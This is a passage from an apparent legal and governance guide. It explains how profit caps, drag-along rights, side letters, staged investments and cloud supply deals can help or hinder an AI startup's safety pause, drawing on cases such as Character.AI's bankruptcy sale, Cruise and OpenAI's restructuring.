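Weiss doubts that caps reliably favor safety, because they can also discourage investors from taking risks that would make a product safer. In Weiss's example, two people each own half of a company worth $100 million. A new safety feature has an equal chance of raising its value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. An owner without a cap gains $2.5 million on average. An owner whose payout is capped at $50 million gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails, an average loss of $2.5 million.

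The same thing happens if the example company's investors can never receive more than $80 million, twice their investment. Rebuilding the assistant would then pay them $27.5 million on average instead of $37.5 million, so they would prefer the $40 million from an immediate sale even more strongly. A cap of 100 times their investment, or $4 billion, would not affect the choice.

But the $80 million cap would help if the investors were considering the hasty launch with a 10% chance of making the company worth $1 billion. The cap would cut their average payout from $44.5 million to $12.5 million, so they would prefer the $35 million sale. A low cap can discourage both reckless bets on enormous profits and patient investment in safety.

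Caps have less effect on investors who want something other than a return on their stock. A technology company may invest to gain early access to a model, recruit its developers, or create demand for its own products. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% ranked financial goals above strategic ones, and figures showing that deals involving corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023.

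Suppose the example company's investor were a cloud provider that expected to make $25 million in profit from selling computing power if the hasty launch went ahead. Even with the $80 million cap, the investor would receive an average of $37.5 million from the launch, more than the $35 million from the sale. The founders would also need to know what such an investor earns from its other contracts with the company to judge whether a cap would make it more cautious.

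## When investors can force a sale, and what happens to safety promises afterwards

A drag-along right is the stockholders' advance promise to support a sale. It may settle the dispute if the founders want to rebuild the assistant and the investors want to take the $50 million. Before ordering a pause, founders should know who can invoke the right and what a new owner could do with the product after a sale.

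### How a drag-along works

The model clause in NVCA's October 2025 voting agreement covers any sale of more than half the company's votes, as well as mergers and asset sales that trigger the liquidation preference. An agreed percentage of the preferred stockholders must approve the sale in writing and invoke the clause. The parties can also require approval from the board, and from a majority of the common stock held by founders and other large holders who still work at the company.

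Many buyers want nearly all of a company's shares, and the clause stops a few small stockholders from holding out. The drafters explain that it is not generally meant to let investors force a sale alone. But investors can do so if the clause requires approval from neither the board nor the common stockholders. A footnote revised in October 2025 gives the parties a reason to leave out the board, because the board's role in triggering the clause can expose directors to claims like those in *Trados*.

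Delaware law still requires the board to approve a merger or a sale of substantially all the assets. It does not require board approval when a buyer purchases shares directly from stockholders, so investors who expect to lose a board vote will prefer a share sale.

Once the named groups approve the sale, the other stockholders must vote for it or sell the same proportion of their shares as the investors are selling. They must also sign the sale documents, which may include a release of legal claims, and oppose any proposal that could delay the deal. An optional part of the clause lets a person chosen by the investors vote and sign for a founder who fails to act within five business days of the company's request.

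The model clause also protects stockholders who are forced to sell. Holders of the same class must receive the same price per share, and the charter's liquidation preferences determine how the classes divide the money. Stockholders vouch only for their own shares and cannot owe more than they receive, except for their own fraud. Only officers, directors and employees, which would include the founders, can be required to promise the buyer that they won't compete. The clause sets no minimum price and no conditions on what the buyer does with the product.

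### Applying the clause to the $50 million offer

The larger fund holds 65% of the example company's preferred stock, so it can approve a sale for all the preferred stockholders if the threshold is a majority. Suppose the two founders each own a third of the common stock, and only the founders' approval counts among the common stockholders under the clause.

| Approval needed besides the preferred stockholders' | Who decides | Likely result |
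|---|---|---|
| Common stock held by people who work there | The two founders | No sale, because they expect $30 million on average from the pause and $6.7 million from the sale |
| The board | The independent director, if the founders and investors disagree | Depends on whether that director believes in the repair |
| Neither, and the buyer purchases shares | The larger fund | The fund can force the sale |

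The larger fund would receive $26 million from the sale and about $24.4 million on average from the pause. That small difference could end the pause in the third case, even though the founders and other common stockholders hold 60% of the votes.

The common stockholders' approval is less secure than it looks, because a founder's shares count only while that founder is employed at the company. If the investor directors and the independent director dismiss the chief executive, his shares no longer count and the other founder decides alone. Buying that founder's support would still cost about $11.7 million, far more than the $2.5 million the investors gain by selling. If both founders leave, nobody may be left to give the approval, and the parties could end up in court over whether the sale still needs it.

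### Influence without a vote

Investors may get the outcome they want without invoking the clause. Suppose the larger fund can force the sale, and the buyer plans to relaunch the assistant within weeks. The founders would rather finish the repair, but if they refuse to relaunch early, a new owner may put the unrepaired product back in clinics. They might therefore agree to relaunch early with a warning on every dose recommendation. The minutes would show a decision by the founders, and an outside assessor looking for a forced sale wouldn't find one.

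Weiss argues that directors appointed to protect the public may give in to investors if the alternative is watching the company fail, even when the directors' aims perfectly match society's. The threat is strongest once a buyer has named a price, and rumors can add to it if engineers start looking for other jobs or clinics put off renewing their contracts.

The same threat can prevent harm. In the earlier example of a hasty launch, the founders had nothing to lose by releasing version 2 untested. Investors who could force the $35 million sale would have a way to stop them.

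### What dragged stockholders can still do in court

When a merger forces stockholders out for cash, Delaware law normally gives them a right of appraisal, which lets them ask a judge to determine the fair value of their shares. This right could matter a lot at the example company, where the common stockholders expect far more from the pause than from the sale.

In *Manti Holdings v. Authentix* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court held that stockholders can give up their appraisal rights in advance. Minority stockholders of Authentix had agreed not to seek appraisal if the company was sold. The private equity firm Carlyle, which controlled Authentix, later arranged a sale that paid them little or nothing for their common stock. The court enforced the agreement, stressing that these were sophisticated investors who had lawyers and had bargained over its terms. It is less certain that a court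 would enforce such a waiver against a junior engineer who signed a standard form when exercising options.

The same stockholders had more success with a claim for breach of fiduciary duty. In 2022, the Court of Chancery held that their promise to "raise no objection" to a sale did not bar that claim. NVCA advises that a waiver of either right must mention it expressly, and its model clause waives both.

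*New Enterprise Associates v. Rich* (2023) tested investors' explicit promise not to sue over a company's sale. After Fugue, a cloud security startup, struggled to find a buyer, a group led by the investor George Rich put in new money on terms that required the earlier investors to give up their preferred stock. Those investors, including the venture firm New Enterprise Associates, also signed a drag-along containing the promise. They later alleged that after a buyer showed interest, the directors issued cheap stock and options to insiders, then sold the company.

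The Court of Chancery held that such a promise can be valid if it is limited to a specific kind of transaction and is reasonable in the circumstances. Judges consider, for example, whether the stockholders understood the promise and had a real choice about signing it. But it cannot protect people who intentionally harm the stockholders. The funds' complaint plausibly alleged intentional harm, so their claims could proceed.

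If the example company's larger fund forces the $50 million sale because it honestly doubts the repair will work, founders who signed a similar promise will probably have no claim. They would have a better case if the fund had hidden successful test results to make the offer look attractive. Neither decision helps someone whose only complaint is that the sale endangered patients, because directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders.

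### Which promises bind a buyer

A sale affects safety promises differently depending on whether the buyer acquires the company's shares or only its assets. A buyer of the shares gets the company with its existing contracts and debts, while a buyer of the assets can generally choose which obligations to take on.

| Promise | After a purchase of shares | After a purchase of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution or internal safety policy | The new directors can repeal it | It does not bind the buyer |
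| Charter clause or PBC status | A buyer with all the votes can remove it | It does not bind the buyer |
| Contract with a clinic | It still binds the company until it ends or the clinic agrees to a change | It binds the buyer only if the buyer takes it over |
| License to use another company's model or data | It continues unless its terms let the owner end it after a change of control | The buyer often needs the owner's consent |
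| Regulator's order | It still binds the company | It may bind the buyer if it covers successors |

A company's public promises can also still apply after a sale. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission warned Facebook and WhatsApp that WhatsApp would still have to honor its privacy promises after Facebook bought it. Most safety policies are harder to enforce this way, because companies usually reserve the right to change them.

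The sale contract can add new promises, but somebody must be able to enforce them after closing. The old stockholders have been paid and have little reason to sue, and most sale contracts give outsiders no right to sue. If a buyer promised to keep the assistant off until a laboratory had tested it, then broke that promise, there might be no one with both the right and a reason to object.

Google's purchase of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, shows how hard such promises are to check. Google reportedly paid £400 million in January 2014. DeepMind's founders had reportedly insisted that an ethics board oversee the technology and that nobody use it for military purposes. Google never published the full terms or named the board's members. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had rejected DeepMind's long campaign for a more independent legal structure. Google merged the laboratory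 with its own Brain research team in 2023.

In 2024, TIME reported that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations. In February 2025, Google removed its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its company-wide principles. These events do not prove that Google broke the 2014 agreement, which may have been narrower than reported or may have changed since. But outsiders have not seen the terms, so they cannot judge whether Google has complied, and no outside body is known to have a right to enforce them.

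### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A large company can get most of what it wants from a startup without buying it. In each of three deals in 2024, a technology giant hired a startup's leaders and many of its researchers and paid to license its technology, while the startup remained a separate company. The payments below come from press reports, not published contracts.

| Startup | Who hired the team | Reported payment | What investors reportedly received |
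|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft | About $650 million | 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had invested |
| Adept | Amazon | About $330 million | Roughly what they had invested |
| Character.AI | Google | About $2.7 billion | A buyout valuing the company at about $2.5 billion |

These deals probably would not trigger NVCA's standard drag-along. The version in its 2020 term sheet covers a transfer of at least half the votes and a sale or *exclusive* license of substantially all the assets. The licenses in these deals were reportedly non-exclusive, and a company does not own its employees, who can leave for another company. An investor could argue that the license and the departures together amount to disposing of the business, but Delaware courts read preferred stockholders' special rights strictly. Competition regulators may take a broader view. Britain's competition authority treated the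 Inflection deal as a merger in September 2024, then cleared it.

Investors still have bargaining power. Suppose a technology company pays the example company $50 million for a non-exclusive license and hires both founders. If the board distributed that money as an ordinary dividend, with preferred stock sharing as if converted, the investors would receive $20 million, compared with $40 million in a sale. But the company needs their consent to pay dividends or buy back stock, so they can hold out for a better split. They would have more leverage if licensing important technology also required an investor director's vote.

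The common stockholders' right to approve a drag-along offers no protection here, because the deal doesn't require forcing anyone to sell their shares. The example company might still own the assistant but lack the engineers who know how to repair it. Its pause policy would not bind the new licensee, so the founders would have to write any safety conditions into the license before they left.

### The sale of Character.AI

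Character.AI kept running its chatbot service after the Google deal but filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. In bankruptcy, stockholders lose most of the control the financing documents gave them, and a judge must approve a sale of the business. According to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows.

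Two days after the Character.AI bankruptcy filing, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes their concern that the company's limits on minors' use were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

Users' private conversations were another concern. Federal law restricts a bankrupt company from selling personal data if its privacy policy forbids the transfer. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the policy here "ambiguous" and wanted an ombudsman to advise the judge. But the chatbot had told users who asked about privacy that it would not share anything without permission. The states later secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed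 data sale, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a notice from Oregon's justice department.

Character.ai's template for a sale contract left out all nine conditions the states had proposed, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On November 16, the company signed an opening deal with Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC for $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. Under that contract, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the seller's statements about privacy consents, age checks and minors expired at closing, and the buyer made no privacy or safety commitments after that. The contract also required a court order that let user data move without further consent and freed the buyer from liability for earlier conversations.

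By November 23, the coalition had grown to 42 attorneys general, who filed a fuller objection. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Chats touched on self-harm, eating disorders and sex, and the company had linked them to users' profiles and internet addresses. The proposed terms would let the buyer ignore deletion requests and resell the data. The states asked the judge to reject the terms, exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from the sale, and impose conditions to protect users.

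The states also objected that nobody had disclosed who was behind Smirks and Pangs, which was one day old when Character.AI chose it. The judge let Smirks and Pangs open the auction on condition that the company name its backer. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won Character.AI's bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million, more than three times the opening price. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Character.AI announced the results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion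 of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Under the winning deal, the buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, but adults' chats will transfer so that those users can keep using the service.

Excluding minors' data met one of the states' main demands, but it can protect only users the company has identified as minors, and many children may have registered as adults. The announcement describes the buyer as committed to high safety and privacy standards, but lists no specific duties to delete data, refuse to resell it or keep the limits on minors' use. As of December 5, 2026, the court had not ruled on the sale. It had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete the sale around December 31.

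If the example company went bankrupt during a pause, a buyer could likewise acquire the assistant without taking on the old board's safety policy. The judge could attach conditions, but somebody would have to ask for them within a few weeks. Clinics and patients would struggle to do that unless they already knew about the dosing error.

### Protections to negotiate

The founders' first priority should be to keep the drag-along clause's requirement that common stockholders approve a sale. That vote should exclude common stock that investors get by converting preferred shares, and include all current employees who own stock, so that dismissing one founder does not decide the result. The clause should also name a group to take the founders' place if they leave.

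A price floor adds protection and works best as a minimum payment to common stockholders. If that minimum were $30 million, a buyer would need to offer $70 million to cover both it and the investors' 1x non-participating preference, so the $50 million offer would not qualify. But a high floor could block a sale that would have prevented a reckless launch. Letting a majority of the common stockholders waive the floor would help, though founders who preferred to gamble might refuse.

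*Drag-Along Rights*, a guide by the venture firm CRV, recommends requiring a genuine third-party buyer, so that a large stockholder cannot trigger the clause by moving shares to an affiliate. It also recommends written notice of the buyer, price and main terms before anyone has to comply. The founders could also ban use of the clause during the first 90 days of a safety pause. The company would spend $3.6 million in that time and have more than five months of cash left, so investors would have no urgent need to sell.

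Founders should also ask the buyer for commitments. Suppose the $50 million buyer agreed to keep the assistant off for three months and cut its price by the $3.6 million this would cost. The investors would still receive their $40 million, but the common stockholders would receive $6.4 million instead of $10 million. The investors therefore have little financial reason to resist the promise, and the founders would have to decide how much they were willing to pay for it.

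The contract should give the clinics or an independent body the right to enforce that promise in court. The company could also write the promise into its contracts with clinics before any sale, because those contracts still bind the company after someone buys its shares. A buyer that purchased the company's assets instead would have to take over those contracts or negotiate new ones if it wanted the clinics' business.

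The directors must be free to choose the safer buyer. Impact Terms, a collection of contract language for mission-driven investments, suggests expressly permitting a company to accept a lower offer that better serves its mission. That permission would carry less legal risk in a PBC, because in an ordinary corporation it might conflict with *Revlon*. If investors will not accept PBC status at signing, Impact Terms also offers a drag-along for converting later, in which all stockholders promise to vote for the conversion if named groups approve it.

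To cover a deal like Character.AI's with Google, the founders could require the same approval from common stockholders for any large technology license tied to the hiring of, say, a third of the engineers. Those engineers could still resign, but the common stockholders could block the license until the other side agreed to respect the pause and pay for enough staff to finish the repair.

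## Side letters, staged payments and supply contracts

Investors and suppliers can also influence a safety pause through agreements that outsiders seldom see. A side letter may entitle one fund to early notice of a fault. An investor may hold back part of its money until the product launches, and a cloud contract may commit the company to spending it cannot suspend. These terms affect who learns of a danger and how long the company can afford to deal with it, though they rarely give anyone a vote on safety.

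### What one investor may learn first

Many venture funds ask for a management rights letter, usually because of American pension law. If private pension plans hold 25% or more of a fund, its investments may legally count as pension assets, which brings strict duties. A fund can avoid this by keeping at least half its money in operating companies whose management it has a contractual right to influence. The letter gives the fund that right, normally by letting it consult managers on important business questions, inspect the company's records and, if it has no board seat, receive board papers and address the board. Managers must hear the fund's objections to a safety pause, but they don't have to accept them.

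Larger investors also have information rights, which usually cover the annual budget and regular accounts. At the example company, these investors would notice a pause within weeks because the monthly figures would show a drop in sales. The company can ordinarily withhold trade secrets and legal advice. A side letter can remove those exceptions for one investor, so founders should compare the letter with the main agreement line by line.

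They could borrow a distinction from GM Cruise Holdings' *Form of Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2018), which governed the self-driving car company Cruise. It defines technical information to include source code and anything else that could help a third party reverse-engineer the technology, but to exclude the technology's performance and general characteristics. Under a similar definition, the example company could tell investors how often its assistant recommends a wrong dose without disclosing which inputs cause the error.

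Duties to notify investors need the most care. Suppose a side letter gives one fund the right to hear of any "material security issue" within two business days. On a Monday, engineers find a flaw that could let an attacker read patients' conversations, and it will take 14 days to fix. The fund learns of it by Wednesday, but the clinics may not hear for another 12 days. Confidentiality clauses commonly let an investor share company information with its own partners, affiliates and advisers, so dozens of people might know about the flaw before it is fixed. Some of them may advise a competitor, and any of their email accounts could leak.

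The duty would be safer if it began when the company had released a fix or an attack had happened. Before then, the company could tell investors that it is working on a serious problem and what the work may cost. The letter should also say that investors receive no technical details before the affected customers do.

A most-favored-investor clause can extend such a duty to more investors, because it entitles its holder to any better terms the company later gives someone else. If three early investors have the clause and the company promises early notice to a new fund, it may owe early notice to all four. The clause also tends to give its holders new rights without the duties attached to them. If the new fund promised not to oppose a safety pause in return for more information, the early investors might claim the information without making the promise. Founders can prevent both problems by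 limiting the clause to price, or by requiring anyone who claims a benefit to accept the obligations that came with it.

Exclusivity can help or hurt. In 2024 OpenAI asked investors not to fund its rivals, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*. An investor who honors that request is less likely to pass news of a flaw to a competitor. Few young companies could demand this, but they could ask to withhold technical information from any fund that owns part of a rival.

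An investor that is also a customer may want exclusivity for itself. If a hospital chain bought stock in the example company and became its only permitted buyer in one state, the company could not refuse the chain without losing all its sales there. The contract should let the company sell to others if it suspends the chain for unsafe use.

### Are investors' responsible-AI promises enforceable?

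Some investors have tried to put values into the term sheet itself. In *Introducing the World Positive Term Sheet*, Joaquin (2017) proposed adding a page on values for founders and investors to sign. The venture firm Obvious, where Joaquin invests, published a sample for an imaginary energy company, with specific plans such as five days of paid volunteering a year and recruiting a woman to the vacant independent board seat. But nearly all the plans are the company's, and Joaquin describes the terms as "about alignment not enforcement". They are not meant to affect the legal documents unless the company is a public benefit corporation.

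Later promises about AI were also hard to enforce. In November 2023 the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs published voluntary commitments that several dozen venture firms supported. The firms said they would make reasonable efforts to encourage responsible practices at the companies they fund. A founder whose investors pressed for an early relaunch could quote the commitments to them, and might embarrass them, but would have little basis for a lawsuit.

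To be enforceable, a promise needs to be in a contract with the company and say what the investor must do. The example company could ask each fund to sign this:

> The investor will not refuse, delay or reduce a payment because the company has suspended a product under its safety policy.

A judge could tell whether a fund had broken that promise, and the unpaid sum would be a starting point for measuring the damage. But the fund can bind only itself, and its director must still use independent judgment on the board, so the promise cannot guarantee a vote for the pause.

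### Paying in stages

A promise about payment matters most when an investor pays in stages. Foley gives the example of a fund that pays $5 million of a $10 million investment at closing and the rest when the company reaches an agreed level of annual revenue. Drug developers have long raised money this way, often with payments linked to regulatory approvals. Foley now sees the practice spreading to younger technology companies, and disputes increasing as it spreads.

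In October 2025, NVCA added tranche mechanics that include an annex to the stock purchase agreement where the parties can define milestones. They also include an optional penalty that converts an investor's preferred stock to common stock if the investor fails to make a required payment.

The penalty could be severe. Suppose version 2 launches, the larger fund fails to pay its $6.5 million share of the second payment, and the company later sells for $50 million. The fund's existing stock converts, so it loses its $26 million preference. If the smaller fund keeps its own $14 million preference, the larger fund gets only about $10.9 million. But this penalty doesn't help a company that pauses before reaching the milestone, because the investors don't owe it anything yet.

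### A three-month pause and an eight-month cash supply

The example company spends $1.2 million a month, so its first $10 million lasts 8.3 months. Version 2 is due in month 6, when $2.8 million should remain. The second $10 million would keep the company going until month 16.7.

If the engineers stop work on version 2 for three months to fix the dosing error, the launch moves to month 9. The company needs $10.8 million to get that far, $800,000 more than it has, so it runs out of money about 20 days before the launch that would have brought in $10 million.

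| Situation | Cash at launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | $2.8 million | Investors pay $10 million, and cash lasts until month 16.7 |
| Three-month pause, milestone expires after month 6 | None | Investors owe nothing, and cash runs out after 8.3 months |
| Three-month pause, deadline moves to month 9 | $0.8 million short | Investors would owe $10 million at launch, but the company may not survive to claim it |
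| Three-month pause, deadline moves and investors pay $3.6 million early | $2.8 million | Investors pay the other $6.4 million, and cash lasts until month 16.7 |

Extending the deadline is therefore not enough on its own. It does preserve a claim to the $10 million, which might persuade a bank to lend the missing $800,000, but the investors' veto over borrowing could stop the loan. An early payment equal to the cost of the pause solves the problem, and the investors still pay no more than they originally agreed to:

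> If the company suspends work or sales to investigate a credible risk of injury, the milestone date moves back by the length of the suspension, up to 90 days. At the start of each month of suspension, the investors will pay $1.2 million of the second payment early.

Investors can reasonably object that this clause makes them pay $3.6 million before they know whether the product works, when they split the investment so that they could stop paying if it disappointed them. Founders who are late for ordinary reasons might also call the delay a safety pause. An outside tester could confirm that the fault is real before the first early payment, and the clause could apply only once.

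If the investors still refuse, the company has to save the money itself. Spending about 7% less from the beginning would make the $10 million last to month 9. If managers wait until month 6, they have to cut spending by 22%, probably by losing some of the people they need for the repair. Foley advises founders to plan their cash both with and without the later payment, and they should do it before signing because waiting makes the cuts larger.

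The time investors have to pay also affects how long the company can delay the launch. With $2.8 million in hand at month 6, the company can afford a delay of about 70 days if the investors pay on the day of the launch. If they have 50 days to pay, the company spends another $2 million while it waits, so it can afford a delay of only about 20 days.

The definition of the milestone affects safety even if nobody pauses. A payment on "launch" rewards the company for releasing version 2, whatever its condition. A payment for passing agreed dosing tests at an outside laboratory would reward it for making the product ready. Foley recommends objective, auditable criteria and a clear rule on who decides. The laboratory's result should determine whether the company has met the milestone. The board is a poor judge because its investor directors work for funds that keep $10 million if the milestone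 is not met, while its founders may lose the company.

### SoftBank and Cruise

A much larger staged deal financed Cruise, which General Motors controlled. According to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2018), a securities filing, SoftBank's Vision Fund would pay $900 million at closing and the remaining $1.35 billion, 60% of the total, when Cruise's vehicles were ready for commercial deployment. General Motors would appoint five directors and SoftBank could nominate one.

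Under Section 2.02 of the operating agreement, the company can notify SoftBank once it expects to be ready within 120 days, and missing that forecast is not a breach. The section sets no final date for readiness, so a safety delay would have postponed the $1.35 billion without forfeiting it. Cruise could withstand such a delay more easily than a startup could, because its parent company was investing $1.1 billion and could afford to add more.

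Once Cruise gave notice that it was ready, SoftBank had up to 50 days to pay, subject to regulatory approval. If SoftBank missed the deadline, it would lose its main consent rights until it paid, and its 7% annual return would stop. After another 15 days, the return would fall permanently to 3.5%, and its original preferred shares would convert into 37.5% fewer common shares. A young company could reasonably ask for a simpler version of these penalties.

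Accounts differed on whether Cruise had met the milestone. Robotics 24/7's *Cruise to Get $1.35B More From SoftBank to Commercialize Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Kyle Vogt, then interim chief executive, as saying that SoftBank had agreed to pay when Cruise "started operating fully driverless cars", and that Cruise had done so. Fortune (2022) also reported that Cruise achieved this in February 2022. But in March, Transport Topics' *GM Buys SoftBank’s $2.1 Billion Stake in Cruise* described the condition as deploying vehicles in a ride-sharing business, and said Cruise had yet to do that. The contract used a third test, *readiness* to deploy driverless vehicles commercially, and section 2.02 names no outside party to decide whether Cruise had met it.

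Nobody had to settle the question because, according to General Motors' *GM Announces Additional Investment in Cruise* (2022), the carmaker bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion and made the $1.35 billion investment itself. SoftBank left with 2.3 times what it had paid in. Its second payment was therefore no longer a consideration when Cruise suspended its driverless service in 2023.

The example company has no parent company to step in. If its founders and investors disagreed about whether version 2 was ready, a two-month argument could use up most of the money left at month 6. Their contract should name an expert who must decide within, say, ten days.

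### OpenAI's restructuring condition

A milestone can also be a change in who controls the company. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, reportedly on condition that it restructure within two years. According to heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co*, the restructuring had to end the nonprofit board's control and the limits on investors' profits.

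Unlike SoftBank, these investors had already paid, so the condition set what they could take back. Press accounts differ. heise online reported that investors could ask for their money back or try to negotiate a larger stake, and ITPro said that only some of them had such terms. The Peak, citing documents seen by The New York Times, said the investment would turn into debt. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported that OpenAI would have to repay the $6.6 billion plus 9% interest.

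If that last account is right, two years' interest would have added about $1.2 billion, for a total of $7.8 billion, compared with OpenAI's reported 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion. The pressure then increased because half of a further $40 billion round also depended on the restructuring, according to PYMNTS's *Half of OpenAI’s Pending $40 Billion Funding Round Depends on Restructuring*.

The restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025 left the nonprofit in control, so the investors did not get everything the reported condition required. The company's chair, Bret Taylor, said it made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware (Fortune, 2025). California's attorney general said the state had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

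A repayment condition would be far more dangerous for the example company, which would have $10 million in the bank and might owe its investors $40 million. The investors could offer to wait if the company relaunched the assistant, and the directors would have little choice but to agree. Converting the investment into debt would make this worse, because the legal limits on buying back stock do not protect a company from its lenders. Founders should refuse any condition requiring them to repeal a pause policy or give up public benefit status, and should ask that repayment never fall due during a safety pause.

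### When a supplier is also an investor

AI companies often raise money from the businesses that sell them computing power. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examines three cases. It lists investments of $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, and of $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. FTC staff read confidential contracts and internal documents, but the public version blacks out many details and often does not say which partnership a term came from.

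All three developers committed to spend heavily on their investors' cloud services. According to public reports, Anthropic committed at least $4 billion to Amazon's and at least $3 billion to Google's. The FTC calls this "circular spending" because much of the investment returns to the investor as revenue. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little, because if its partner ran out of money it could use the equipment itself or sell the capacity to others.

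Circular spending can make a company seem more able to afford a pause than it is. Suppose a cloud provider offers the example company $10 million on condition that it spends $8 million of that on the provider's service. The company spends $1.2 million a month, of which $300,000 goes to computing and $900,000 to everything else. The $8 million would cover computing for more than two years, but the remaining $2 million would cover salaries and other costs for just over two months. If the contract also sets a minimum monthly payment, the company must keep paying for computers it has little use for during a pause.

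Other terms govern when models are released. At least one partnership effectively stopped the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud. One cloud company described simultaneous access to models and updates as its "core ask". Withdrawing a model everywhere would not obviously break such a rule. But a developer might need the cloud provider's cooperation to try a repaired model with a few of its own customers first, or to release an urgent security fix. A supply contract should exempt such trials and urgent fixes.

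The partnerships also gave investors a close view of the developers' work. At least one provided for advance notice of important decisions, and one cloud company saw weekly revenue trends. Some arrangements placed engineers inside the partner company. These engineers could learn of a vulnerability before the developer's board, so their confidentiality terms may matter more than the notice clause in a side letter.

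Shared technology can make it hard for an AI developer to leave a supplier. The FTC found that developers and cloud companies planned to design chips together to suit the developers' models. A company that adapts its product to one supplier's chips may need months to switch to another's. Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, invested in OpenAI in the 2024 round.

The report does not show that any supplier used these terms to force a release or end a pause. It says it is not a legal or economic analysis, and its evidence from the companies ends in September 2024. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) considered the report's significance uncertain under the new administration. The three partnerships are also far larger than anything a young company would sign, although a small company has less power to resist the same terms.

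### Can money and knowledge outweigh votes?

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so a count of votes would miss whatever influence they have. Weiss argues that such counts are often misleading. Investors who pay in stages gain power as the company's cash runs down, and if they decline to pay more, other investors may take it as a warning. Technology companies can withhold computing power as well as money. Founders also have leverage, since a company may be worth little without the people who understand its product.

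Weiss illustrates the argument with directors who care only about society's interests. They can add a safety feature that raises a product's net value to society by 10 points. Their only investor threatens to close the company unless they release the product at once, without the feature. Closing the company has a net value to society of zero.

| Value without feature | Value with feature | Directors' choice if free | Choice under threat | Loss to society |
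|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add feature, then release | Release nothing | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add feature, then release | Release without feature | 10 |

The threat does the most harm in the last row, where the unfinished product is still better than none. There, society loses the safety feature even though the directors act sensibly and in good faith. If the example company's assistant helps more patients than it injures, even a board with no interest in profit might relaunch it unrepaired to keep the company in business.

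The investors' threat is the weak point in this example. Suppose closing the company would return $10 million to its investors, and a successful repair would make it worth $100 million. With their 1x preference, the investors would give up $30 million to avoid paying $10 million that they had already set aside and that would have bought them more stock. Directors who believed in the repair could reasonably treat the threat as a bluff. The threat is more credible if the investors doubt the repair, or if the fund is so large that the loss hardly matters to it.

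With a milestone clause, the investors don't have to bluff about withholding the money, because they don't owe it until version 2 launches. So some of the power that Weiss calls informal comes from contracts, which founders can negotiate.

Weiss's main real example is OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the formal power to remove him as chief executive and used it. Microsoft then announced that it would hire him, and nearly all the employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Five days later the board reinstated him, and three of the four directors who had supported his removal lost their seats. In a remark quoted in the FTC report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said during the crisis that his company had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. The directors' votes gave them little control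 if the company's staff and technology could go elsewhere.

In the later restructuring, by contrast, two attorneys general who supplied no money or computing power used their legal authority to obtain changes to the plan, and the nonprofit kept control even though investors had billions of dollars at stake. At Cruise, SoftBank's hold over $1.35 billion mattered less once General Motors was willing to provide the same sum. Weiss warns against drawing general conclusions from OpenAI and Anthropic alone, and these additional cases don't establish a rule either. They suggest that control over money gives the most power when the company has no other source of funds and no outside authority is involved.

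Weiss recommends asking who is most indispensable to the company. The example company can answer this by estimating, for each party, how long it could continue if that party withdrew and how long finding a replacement would take. The times below are assumptions.

| Who withdraws | How long the company could continue | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who owe the second payment | 8.3 months | 4 to 6 months |
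| Cloud provider | A few days | 1 month |
| Developer of the underlying AI model | A few days | 2 months, including new dosing tests |
| Engineer who best understands the dosing error | Sales could continue, but the repair would stall | 3 months |

On these figures, the investors are the least urgent problem at the start, provided the founders begin looking for other money early. By month 6 only 2.3 months of cash remain, less time than a new round would take, so the investors have much more power. The cloud provider and the model developer have no vote, but either could stop the assistant within days at any time. That could be useful if the founders ignored a dangerous fault, but either supplier could also use a billing dispute to extract a concession.

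The founders can narrow these gaps without changing the board. They could train a second engineer on the dosing code and keep a tested copy of the assistant ready to run on another cloud. They should also ask both suppliers to give 90 days' notice, which would be long enough to replace either one, before ending service for any reason other than a serious security or legal problem.

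## Giving a trust or committee power over safety

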